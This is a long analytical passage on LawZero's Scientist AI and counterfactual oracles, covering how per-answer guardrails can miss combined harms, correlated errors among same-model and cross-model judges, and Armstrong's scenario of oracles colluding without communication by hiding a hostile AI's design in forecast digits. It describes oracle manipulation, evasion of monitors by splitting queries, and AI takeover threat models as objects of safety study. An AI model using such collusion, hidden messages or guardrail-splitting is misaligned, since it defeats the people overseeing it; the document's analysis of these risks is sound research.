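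### Forecasts that outlast their version

Later versions also complicate the question. Suppose the city asks for the chance of a flood within ten years, and the developers release a new version every year. Withholding the present version's answers does not prevent the release of later versions' answers, which will have their own version numbers. The present version must therefore predict those answers and how the city will respond to them.

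Later versions will probably give answers similar to the present version's. The averaging rule for Bayesian posteriors applies to later versions as well as earlier ones, so the present version's best estimate of next year's answer to the same query is the answer it would give now. This estimate can shift if withholding the forecast changes events, because later versions learn from data that earlier answers have altered. Otherwise, withholding a ten-year forecast mostly delays its influence by a year. A forecast for next month would usually avoid this problem, since no successor would appear in time.

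A participant in an online discussion of Armstrong's counterfactual oracles described a more dangerous kind of overlap between oracles that seek reward. Suppose an oracle predicts two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over tomorrow. That AI could reward the oracle for including in its answer a message that would persuade any readers to build the AI sooner, and it could do so even if nobody reads the answer. An oracle running a day earlier could then make the same deal with the AI that was built sooner. If the periods the oracles predict overlap, a chain of such deals could bring a message back from decades ahead.

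The participant proposed using only short-range oracles, and never using one within the prediction range of another, but saw serious drawbacks. The rule would need worldwide coordination, and it would protect only the past, because the safety of people today would depend on whether others keep following it. Those others would be tempted to break it, since longer and overlapping ranges give more power.

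Another participant objected that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in the world where the oracle's answer is hidden to benefit itself in a different world where people read the answer. The discussion also produced a milder rule. If people hide the answer of an oracle that predicts N days ahead, they stop using all oracles for N days, and insurance compensates the clients. The oracle predicts only what happens when its answer is hidden, so people need to stop using the others only in that case and can otherwise use oracles as often as they like.

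A Scientist AI that wants no reward could not be bribed in this way. Its versions would still overlap in the ordinary way, but a strict rule against overlap would hurt the city. Planning and building a wall takes years, so the council needs forecasts that extend well beyond the next release.

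## Whether many instances can cause together a harm that no single one causes

The Scientist AI's main protection against a harmful answer is its guardrail, which checks one answer at a time. Every answer can pass this check while the answers together do serious harm. Similarly, Fornasiere and colleagues point out in a footnote about recommendation algorithms that rapid changes to a connected environment can be catastrophic even if each change looks minor. The 2026 design measures risk both for a single answer and for the whole system, and the two measures can give different results.

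### Risk from one answer and risk from the whole system

Both measures use log-odds. The log-odds of an event with probability p are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising the probability of a harm from 1% to 50% raises its log-odds from about −4.6 to 0. Raising it from one in a million to one in ten thousand also adds about 4.6, because the odds again grow about a hundredfold. The log-odds scale therefore gives weight to changes in the risk of rare disasters, even when the probability stays small.

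Let H be a harmful event that the designers have described in words, for example that the system has escaped human oversight. Bengio and colleagues define the risk that releasing an answer q adds, in a deployment context c, as

Δrel = logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(Q̃(y | x) = noprediction))

The Scaffold withholds the answer if the Predictor's estimate of the log-odds of harm is higher by at least a threshold α when the system releases q than when it withholds q. The rule for every other query stays the same, so the comparison uses single removal.

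In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor computes a probability of 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause a harm on the designers' list. That is far too high, so the user receives noprediction.

The second measure covers the whole system. Write γ_Q for the guarded system, meaning the complete rule that gives each query either an answer or noprediction. Its risk is

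a_H(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | do(Q̃ = γ_Q)) − logit Pₙ(H | do(Q̃ ≡ noprediction))

In the last term, the system withholds every answer, which is joint removal. Pₙ is the ideal posterior, so this measure uses the harm a perfect reasoner with the same data would expect, even if the trained Predictor's estimate is lower. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if a_H exceeds a limit, A_safe, which people must choose.

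### Two answers that both pass

The two measures can disagree under Bengio and colleagues' definitions, although they do not work through such a case. Suppose somebody who wants to make the toxin asks the system two differently worded questions, and either answer would be enough. The chance of harm is 1% if the system withholds both answers and 50% if it releases one or both.

| What happens to the other answer | Harm if the system withholds this one | Harm if it releases this one | Added log-odds | Guardrail's decision |
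|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 50% | 50% | 0 | Release |
| Withheld | 1% | 50% | 4.6 | Withhold |

If the system is going to release the other answer, releasing this one adds nothing. The same is true of the other answer, so the guardrail allows both, and together they add 4.6. If the system is going to withhold the other answer, this one adds 4.6 and the guardrail blocks it. Releasing both and withholding both are therefore stable policies under the guardrail's rule. The case of the two assassins who shoot the same victim has the same structure.

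Nobody has made a mistake in this example. Every estimate is correct, so a better-trained Predictor would not help.

What happens to the other answer is usually uncertain, so let w be the probability the Predictor gives to its release. Let α be 1, so a release may not multiply the odds of harm by more than about 2.7. The chance of harm is then 0.5 if the system releases this answer and 0.01 + 0.49w if it withholds it. The guardrail lets the answer through when w is above about 0.53. Both instances make the same calculation, so the guardrail releases both answers if the Predictor predicts that it will fail, and blocks both if the Predictor predicts that it will work.

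A user could try to exploit this by writing in the query that the other answer is already available. The Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote this, without treating the claim as a fact. The statement could still be evidence, and it might be true.

A guardrail can often reasonably ignore harm that would happen anyway. If the steps for making a toxin are in every chemistry textbook, withholding them achieves little. This reasoning fails when the other source is the same system answering another query, because whoever runs the system could have withheld both answers.

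### Halves of a recipe and drops in a bucket

Harm can also depend on the system releasing both answers. Suppose each answer describes half of the process, and the chance of harm is 50% if the system releases both and 1% otherwise. The guardrail should release one half and block the other, but this requires information about which half the system has already released. Instances have no memory, so the Scaffold must put the history of earlier queries into the context c.

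Without the history, the guardrail again depends on w. With α still at 1, it releases a half whenever it estimates the other half's chance of release at less than about 3.4%. That is sensible if the estimate is correct. But if a group deliberately splits the question among several accounts, two instances can make the same low estimate and both be wrong.

A more ordinary problem is that small increases in risk can add up. Suppose each answer adds only 0.01 to the log-odds, which raises a 1% risk to about 1.01%. No reasonable threshold for a single answer would block such an answer, but if the increases accumulate, 460 of them bring the risk to 50%.

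The safety argument by Bengio and colleagues requires the risk a_H to be below A_safe when the guardrail uses the ideal posterior. They acknowledge that checking each answer does not guarantee this, and that this condition "must be checked or assumed" for the harm and deployment in question. An appendix shows that with unlimited computing power, the safety argument depends on this assumption and the Predictor's accuracy.

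They also suggest dividing the total allowance among the releases, with either a fixed limit for each or a running risk budget. A budget works for the small additions. If A_safe is 1 and the system will release 460 answers, each may add about 0.002, so the guardrail blocks answers that would add 0.01. But a budget alone doesn't stop the two sufficient answers, because each adds 0 and uses none of it.

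The definitions suggest a repair. Put the releases in order, and judge each one on the supposition that the system withholds all later ones. The additions then sum exactly to the difference between the full set of releases and none:

logit(harm after all N) − logit(harm after none) = sum over k of [logit(harm after the first k) − logit(harm after the first k − 1)]

In the example with two sufficient answers, the guardrail blocks both because each adds 4.6 on its own. In the example with two halves, it releases the first and blocks the second. If every release stays within its share of the budget, the total cannot exceed A_safe, at least according to the probabilities the guardrail uses.

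This repair has drawbacks. It blocks an answer that would be safe only because a later answer will contain a warning. It also requires a fixed number of releases, and each answer's share of the total allowance becomes tiny when that number is large. With a million answers and a total allowance of 1, each may add 0.000001. For a 1% risk, that is a change in probability of about one in a hundred million, and a neural network's estimates are unlikely to be that precise.

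### One Predictor and several

The safety guarantee covers only a single Predictor, but one Predictor can have any number of instances. The system-level measure covers the answers to every query, so if it really is below A_safe, the instances of that Predictor together add no more harm than the limit allows, as measured by the ideal posterior.

That assurance covers only one version at a time. Suppose a company runs an old version and a new one, and either version's answers are enough to raise the chance of harm from 1% to 50%. An auditor who silences the old version finds that the new one still brings the risk to 50%, so the old version has an a_H of 0. The same test gives 0 for the new version. Both pass the system-level test, although the a_H of the two together is 4.6. Testing a whole version instead of a single answer therefore leaves the same problem between versions, and it would also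 arise between the systems of two rival companies.

### A guardrail that makes the same mistakes

So far this section has assumed that the guardrail estimates every risk correctly. In practice, the guardrail is the same Predictor answering a different question. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise propose that "another instance of the SAI itself" should filter out harmful queries. Because that instance would have the same weights, it would share any mistaken belief stored in them.

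Language models give some indication of how serious this is. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had produced them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the answer was the model's own, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were. At these ratios, a model that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

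*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a verifier was more likely to accept a wrong solution the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking. The strongest reasoning models gained least from checking themselves and most from checks by a different family of models.

A check by the same model can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages that a verifier can have with unchanged weights. The verifier can compare several attempts at the same task and investigate their differences, focus on one claim, and look up evidence that the first attempts missed. A Scientist AI's guardrail also has a narrower task, but it gets new evidence only if the Scaffold supplies it.

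The guardrail also answers a different question from the one it checks, so the effect of a shared mistake depends on what the mistake is about. If the Predictor wrongly predicts that the toxin is harmless, it will still correctly compute a 55% chance that the steps produce 5 grams, and the guardrail will let out this number, which is useful to a poisoner. If the Predictor instead underestimates how well the steps work and computes 1%, the guardrail may again detect no danger, but this time it could be right, because a wrong and discouraging answer helps a poisoner less.

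With many instances, the first mistake recurs for every user and every rewording. A hundred instances of the guardrail that all classify the toxin as harmless provide about as much protection as one. Guardrails from other developers could add protection, but they may be less independent than they look.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. To measure independence, Kohli used a standard formula for the effective number of votes,

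n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula can never give more than 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

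Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors were even more strongly correlated among accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

Some software engineers had hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and combining the outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for an anti-missile system, and each program ran on a million test cases. Most were extremely reliable,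 and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than independence predicted, and in two cases eight of them failed at once. This happened even though the students had not shared any code, whereas two instances of a Predictor have all their code in common.

### Ten thousand mistakes

Bengio and colleagues' argument that dangerous Predictors are rare depends on how errors combine. They consider harms that need many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, the Scientist AI is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe mental illness in 100 users who were healthy at the start. Causing this harm takes 100 harmful replies to each user, so the guardrail must wrongly approve 10,000 replies.

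Suppose 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the share of Predictors that would make all of them is

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues call this an unstructured heuristic and the 1% illustrative. But readers will remember the number, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. Lonely people may well have similar conversations with a chatbot, and a Predictor that misjudges a reply in one will probably misjudge it in others. The table keeps the 1% and varies how many of the mistakes are independent.

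| How the mistakes are related | Separate mistakes | Share of Predictors that make all of them |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 10,000 | 10^−20,000 |
| Each reply draws the same mistake for all 100 users | 100 | 10^−200 |
| The replies also fall into five kinds | 5 | 10^−10 |
| One mistaken belief causes every mistake | 1 | 10^−2 |

The belief that users who become dependent on a chatbot are getting better could have this effect, because it would make every reply that encourages dependence look safe. If one Predictor in a billion had that belief, the share would be at least 10^−9, no matter how many replies and users the harm required.

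This does not refute the theorem, which makes no assumption of independence. It gives an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group untrained networks by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C_bad is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R_shell were 10^−9 and C_bad were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million, which is still reassuring. But nobody can directly compute either number, and the heuristic is little help in estimating R_shell if errors are strongly related.

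An appendix gives a geometric argument that represents a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly as many dimensions as there are queries. If every direction is equally likely, very few Predictors have errors concentrated in the few dimensions that matter for a particular harm. But the components of a random direction in such a large space are nearly independent, so this simple case comes close to assuming independence again. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that real networks behave this way, and they warn that the argument is weaker if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where many networks are found and the training loss hardly changes. Errors that one set of weights makes across thousands of similar conversations could lie along such a direction.

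Bengio and colleagues' best reply is that a widespread mistake is also easier to correct. The design requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so a false belief about dependence would raise the loss on many of them, and training would tend to correct it. This works if the ideal posterior is right about dependence. If the data suggest that dependence is healthy, the posterior will be mistaken too, and all the instances will approximate it correctly. a_H won't detect the harm either, because it uses the same posterior. Their theorem doesn't cover whether the data reveal the relevant dangers.

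### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

The harms described so far require no intention. Systems with goals could cause a joint harm on purpose, and Armstrong argued in 2019 that his own counterfactual oracles might do so without exchanging messages. Each oracle earns a reward for accuracy only when nobody sees its answer. Armstrong worried that two of them could help each other. Each would include in its answer a design for a hostile AI that, once people built it, would make the other oracle's answer come true. The design could be encoded in the least significant digits of a forecast, where it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

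Suppose a random draw hides each oracle's answer 1% of the time, independently. When the draw hides one answer, and that oracle can earn its reward, people still read the other answer 99% of the time. Let an honest answer earn 0.8 on average in an ordinary world, because the future is uncertain, and a manipulative answer 0.7. If the hostile AI takes over, it arranges events so that the manipulative answer earns 1 and the honest one 0. These invented numbers give the following average rewards when an oracle's own answer is hidden:

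| | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| This oracle is honest | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| This oracle is manipulative | 0.7 | 0.997 |

Both oracles do best if both are manipulative. They can reach this outcome without communicating if each can study the other's program, or if they reason alike and know it. An oracle that follows functional decision theory would see that if it chooses manipulation, an oracle that reasons the same way will too.

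Two oracles that follow causal decision theory would not make this trade, because they ignore this kind of connection. Armstrong accepted this but did not think it was enough, since other people may build oracles that reason differently. Suppose the second oracle follows functional decision theory and commits to the manipulative answer. The first oracle predicts this from the second one's program. It then has to choose between 0.008 and 0.997, and under purely causal reasoning it chooses to be manipulative as well. Armstrong added that if one group controlled all the oracles, it would have simpler solutions available.

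His proposed remedy was a deliberately odd way of choosing:

1. The oracle supposes, as a functional agent would, that it gives some fixed default answer, and that every copy and simulation of it does the same.
2. It works out what the other oracles would do in that case.
3. It holds their behaviour fixed and chooses its own answer as a causal agent would, as if its choice had no connection with theirs.

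If the first oracle is going to give a harmless default answer, the second gains nothing from manipulation, so it is honest. The first then compares 0.8 with 0.7 and is honest too.

Armstrong pointed out several weaknesses in his own method. The second oracle could pretend it will be manipulative whatever happens, or an earlier AI could have built it that way, and the first oracle would have to see through this. The method also gives the oracle a false picture of the world, because the others respond to its real answer, not the default. An agent that reasons this way would also want to build a successor that does not, so the developers would have to make sure the method survives training.

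The method has another weakness, which was debated in the comments. If the oracle can't determine which of several copies it is, it may choose the policy that is best for all of them, and this brings back the cooperation that the method was meant to prevent. Armstrong thought it would be fairly easy to specify that the oracle is the one in this box, answering this question at this time. A commenter objected that a distant superintelligence might be simulating the oracle and feeding it the same words. Armstrong suggested giving such worlds a prior probability of zero. The commenter replied that somebody would have to build this prior into the oracle beforehand, since adding a sentence to the question wouldn't install it. The commenter is right, because a label in the query can distinguish two runs for different customers but can't distinguish a real run from a simulation with the same label.

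### A Predictor with nothing to gain

A Scientist AI has no rewards to put in such a table. LawZero argues that if training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, it has no reason to change those answers to bring about a particular outcome. If so, it would have nothing to offer another instance or to gain from one.

The design ensures this through consequence-invariant training. Under this rule, the training objective, the way training updates the network, and the choice among saved copies of it must not reward or select a Predictor because of the actual or predicted effects of people reading its answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, and training penalises it for forecasting them wrongly.

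Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, in terms of exchanging possible futures that have equal prior probability while leaving the past unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor treats the exchanged futures exactly as it treated the originals, so it can't favour one over another. Training is consequence-invariant if it doesn't tend to favour a Predictor over its counterpart with the futures exchanged.

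In their random walk example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the chance of a step to the right equals the released forecast, which is kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent. A Predictor with a goal could move the marker to position 50 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is to the left of 50 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot do this. Because left and right are symmetrical about the starting point, 0, it must pull toward −50 as strongly as toward 50.

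It could still keep the marker near 0, as Bengio and colleagues note, because a pull toward the centre is symmetrical. Suppose the forecast probability of a move to the right is 3/4 when the marker is left of 0, 1/4 when it is right of 0, and 1/2 at 0. The marker then spends about 97% of its time within three steps of 0. With a forecast of 1/2 everywhere, it would typically be about 80 steps away after 10,000 moves. Each forecast is correct and affects only one step, but together the forecasts determine where the marker spends its time, and this doesn't require a goal.

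Under the uniform prior in the example, the ideal posterior forecast is 1/2 at every position, so a perfectly trained Predictor would not hold the marker anywhere. The protection here comes from accuracy as well as invariance.

A commenter on Armstrong's work described a more alarming case, in which oracles without goals produce a hostile AI. One oracle forecasts share prices and another forecasts crop yields. Each simulates a world without itself and reports the result. Suppose both forecasts contain numbers that encode the same hostile AI. In the world without the crop forecast, people read the share-price forecast and build the AI, which then controls the harvest so that the yields spell out its code. The crop forecast is therefore correct, and the share-price forecast is correct for the same reason, with the roles reversed. Causal decision theory does not help, because neither oracle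 is choosing anything.

This shows that such a pair of forecasts could be self-consistent, but not that a Predictor would arrive at it. If the crop oracle predicts ordinary share prices, it forecasts ordinary crops, and that pair of forecasts is self-consistent too. A Scientist AI also releases only one probability at a time, so at 20 binary digits per answer, a one-megabyte program would take 400,000 answers, all with the right digits. Self-consistent answers that cause harm without any code are a more likely danger. In the threshold example with the bank, two instances that each predict the other will release a high forecast are enough to start a run.

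The commenter proposed that each oracle assume its algorithm returns a blank wherever it runs, including inside the other oracle. If the two oracles were similar, each would then predict a world with no forecast from either. The commenter compared this to running a simulation of the world and changing the result whenever anything in it computes the millionth digit of pi. Intervening to withhold both released forecasts would also remove the circularity, but someone in the discussion objected that whoever asks the question would first have to know about the other oracle.

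Consequence-invariant training also cannot control what happens after developers release a Predictor. It bars developers from choosing among saved copies of a network by how well their published forecasts turned out, but customers will keep whichever forecaster has the best record. They would therefore keep the hundred instances that made a run on the bank more likely.

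## Removing every instance at once: how far "every" reaches and what world is left

If either of two answers would let a poisoner make a toxin, withholding only one does not stop him. Supposing that every instance is silent avoids this problem, but someone has to decide what "every" covers. For the newspaper's forecast about the bank, it could cover other runs of the same query, depositors' rewordings, an older version's answers, a rival company's forecast, and the opinion of an analyst who has read the same accounts. Removing more of these makes the supposed world less like ours.

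### How similar the answers are

Researchers have measured similarity between language models rather than between instances of a Scientist AI, so their results are only a rough guide.

Two identical calls to a language model can produce different text, even with deliberate randomness turned off. The AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that a server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which its chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum and eventually a different word. A blog post about this work, *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, reports that 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different outputs, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Thinking Machines also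 shows how to keep the order of addition constant so that identical calls agree, as the 2025 design for the Scientist AI requires.

Forecasts seem to vary less than wording does across repeated runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation came from differences between the survey responses, and 4% from differences between identical calls. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting system five times on 50 questions from the betting site Polymarket. For at least 94% of the questions, the five probabilities had a standard deviation below 0.10. Variation is greatest in uncertain cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation when a model gave its next token a probability near 0 or 1, but significant variation when the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8.

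This kind of variation hardly reduces the instances' joint influence. Suppose a hundred depositors ask about the bank, and the answers they get vary independently around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the hundred answers will usually be within 0.02 of 0.8, and the average is what influences depositors in the bank examples.

Rewording a question changes the answer more often. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 mostly small or older models on questions of fact and mathematics, using paraphrases they had checked for identical meaning. In the worst case, 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting answers, but overall accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models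 gave the same answer to every paraphrase for roughly 70% to 85% of questions. A depositor who rewords the newspaper's question may therefore well get a different answer, but the average answer across a crowd of depositors who each choose their own wording is less likely to change.

Related models can be almost interchangeable or quite different. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two related models from Meta chose the same wrong option on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. But *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites earlier work that found large changes between two dated versions of one commercial model.

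Rival companies' models also tend to make the same mistakes. On the benchmark with the two Meta models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that erred at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same option about 60% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

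The most relevant evidence concerns forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, after the outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Three forecasters with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula Kohli applied to judges.

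Part of this correlation reflects how hard the events were to foresee. Two forecasters who answered 0.5 to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a bias, so the correlation is weaker evidence of a common bias. But a reader who loses one forecast of 0.5 and finds another is no worse off.

Models also resemble each other on questions with no correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, then scored how similar the responses were in meaning. Unrelated responses score 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, and most metaphors about time compared it to a river.

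Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated responses are the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their similarity score even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% already scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody had collected human responses for comparison, so it is unclear how unusual the remaining similarity is.

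Similar meaning may be a poor guide to shared mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on open-ended requests and then on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models whose open-ended answers were far apart in meaning shared about as many mistakes as pairs whose answers were close. File compression predicted shared mistakes better. Texts with common patterns compress better together than separately, and the pairs with the fewest common patterns shared about half as many mistakes, after allowing for chance, as the pairs with the most. Comparing the forecasts themselves is therefore a better way to find out whether a rival's forecast would replace a withheld one than judging how alike the two systems sound.

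People who reason like the models are the outermost group. Spiro compared how far human and model forecasts were too high or too low in five subject areas. For human forecasts from before ChatGPT's release in 2022, the correlation with the models' forecasts was 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But five areas are very few, and the correlation was −0.28 for later questions. Spiro also looked for signs that models had influenced the forecasters on Metaculus and found none, but the test could easily have missed a small effect.

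### Which answers to remove

Similarity alone does not determine which answers belong in the set. The analyst may agree with the AI because both have read the bank's accounts, and she would hold the same opinion even if no AI had ever made a forecast. She is part of the world the newspaper is asking about, so removing her would only make that world less realistic.

A rival company's forecast is different if the rival's system also takes other AI forecasts into account. Return to the bank where the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.9s and s is the average forecast, with a withheld forecast counting as 0. Suppose five companies have equal shares of the depositors' attention. Each company's system supposes that all its own instances are silent and that the other four companies' forecasts remain. The answer is then

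q = 0.05 / (1 − 0.9 × 4/5)

or about 0.18, the same as for five instances of one Predictor under single removal. Each company has removed everything it controls, but that is only a fifth of what depositors read.

The question is circular if the rival predicts the same event and takes the other forecasts into account. The rival doesn't have to run the same algorithm as the Predictor, and there may be no fact about whether it does. If the rival instead published a fixed number, such as last year's failure rate for banks, the Predictor could take that number as given and the question would not be circular.

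This suggests removing every AI forecast, from any company, that both affects the outcome and depends on what other AI systems are expected to forecast. Human opinions can stay unless they are guesses about the AI's answer.

### Worlds without oracles, or without readers

Hudson and Treutlein go further by proposing a world where no oracle can exist, so people there could not build a replacement for the missing one.

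Such a world is hard to define. Trading programs already make predictions that sometimes fulfil themselves. Hudson and Treutlein's example is the "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices. Investors can also create an asset bubble without any machines. Because predictive ability is a matter of degree, any boundary is likely to exclude some harmless systems and miss some influential ones.

Answers about such a world also have limited uses. Hudson and Treutlein think that world could still produce useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI. Similarly, a regulator could learn how safe a bank would be if nobody had AI forecasts, but not how to regulate banks whose depositors all consult an AI.

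Developers can't collect training examples from this world either. They can hide an answer at random and wait for the outcome, but they can't randomly select a day on which oracles are impossible. Hudson and Treutlein warn that if nobody can check an oracle's predictions about a counterfactual world, training may favour a less accurate version of that world that is easier to predict.

A commenter on their post proposed supposing that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. People would then have no reason to build a second oracle, because it would be as useless as the first, and the world would stay closer to ours. Another commenter objected that people who got no answer would build an oracle that works, and that silencing all oracles requires something like a logical counterfactual. But under the proposal nobody could read the replacement's predictions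 either, and supposing that screens are blank doesn't require a logical counterfactual.

The more serious difficulty is deciding when the forecasts disappear. If every AI forecast about banks vanished this morning, the outage would be in the news, and some depositors would suspect a cover-up. Suppose this raised the chance of a run from 0.05 to 0.15. Then 0.15 would be the correct probability of a run if all the forecasts disappeared today, even though nobody had read one. If the forecasts had been missing for years, there would be no alarm, but the Predictor would have to work out how banking would have developed without them. A compromise is to suppose an outage that depositors expected, such as one the companies had scheduled before anyone doubted this bank.

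### When a wrong forecast is useful

Heitzig's objection that counterfactual answers describe the wrong world becomes more serious as more answers are removed. In the example with a hundred instances, the forecasts miss the true chance of a run by 0.004 when only one answer is removed and by 0.045 when all hundred are removed.

A critic of LawZero's plans adds that a world without the system would differ in other ways, because its electricity and chips would be used for other things and its developers would be doing other work. That objection applies only if one supposes that the system doesn't exist, since a system whose answers nobody reads still uses the same electricity.

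Whether a wrong forecast matters depends on what the forecast is for. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% turns out to be wrong because it leads the unit to give the extra care the patient needs, which lowers the risk to 20%.

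Suppose a doctor and a nurse each consult an instance, and a high forecast from either instance triggers extra care. Single removal fails here as it did for the regulator and the twin instances, because no forecast can be correct if both instances release it. Under joint removal, both correctly answer 90% and the patient gets extra care. A manager who wants to know how many patients will die next month needs to ask a different question that includes the effects of the forecasts.

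### Alternatives to silence

Several approaches avoid the difficulties of an entirely silent world. The table shows each one applied to the bank where the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.9s, with joint removal for comparison.

| Approach | What it removes | Answer for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold every answer | All influence of the answers | 0.05 |
| Replace every answer with a fixed forecast of 0.02 | The influence of the system's own judgement | 0.068 |
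| Hide all answers at the same random times | All influence during those times | 0.05 |
| Report the outcome for each common answer q | The need to guess what other instances release | 0.05 + 0.9q |
| Report a set of probabilities | The choice among self-consistent answers | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Make predictors compete | The reward for steering a decision | One forecast for each possible decision |

Hudson and Treutlein suggest supposing that a simpler oracle, with a fixed set of probabilities, replaces the real one. People in the supposed world then have a forecast to read and less reason to look for another. One could extend this to all instances by intervening on the whole rule for releasing answers, as Bengio and colleagues do when they suppose that every answer is noprediction. If a crude statistical model forecasts 0.02 in place of every instance, the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.02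 = 0.068.

However, whoever chooses the crude model also influences the answer. If the model always forecasts 0.5, the correct answer becomes 0.5. In the example where depositors panic above 0.4, that model would set off the panic. Hudson and Treutlein see a particular risk if the oracle can influence which model replaces it. A formula that people had published before the question came up would be harder to manipulate.

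If all the companies hide their answers at the same random times, developers can compare the counterfactual predictions with real outcomes. The main drawback of these shared outages is that they take a long time to produce enough cases. Suppose each forecast covers a month, and the companies hide all forecasts about banks in 1% of months. They would get one hidden month about every eight years. If they instead chose months at random separately for each of 1,000 towns, they would get about ten cases a month, but depositors could then learn a good deal from forecasts about similar banks in the next town. Outages can also do harm. For example, an intensive care unit that loses its forecasts for a month may fail to give extra care to patients who need it.

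The Scaffold could also suppose that all the instances release the same number q, and work out how the chance of a run depends on q. This extends Bengio and colleagues' query about one released answer. The Predictor doesn't have to guess what the other instances release, because the supposition fixes it. For the bank, raising q by one point raises the chance of a run by 0.9 points. If the Scaffold varied only one of a hundred answers, the effect would be 0.009 points, so the forecasts would look almost harmless.

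A single number doesn't suit every query. An instance that answers the negation should release 1 − q, and the treasurer's instance, which has confidential accounts, should perhaps release something else. One would therefore have to vary a rule for answering instead of a number. Publishing the result is also a problem, because depositors would then react to the whole relationship and not to any particular q. Publication could even help a speculator learn which forecast would start a panic. This approach is probably more useful to auditors than to the public.

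**A set of answers.** Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities by a rule that leaves the system nothing to choose. Let f(C) be the chance of the event if the oracle announces the set C. Readers may narrow C down to some smaller set C′ and act on that instead, so Heitzig requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

This means that C contains exactly the chances that could result if people acted on C or on any part of it, including the empty set, which stands for no answer. Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle reports the smallest, which exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem.

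Heitzig shows that an interval answer often has a simple form. If a higher forecast never lowers the chance of the event, and a few other conditions hold, the interval runs from the event's chance if no answer is given to the self-consistent value reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast from that starting point. For the bank, the interval is 0.05 to 0.5.

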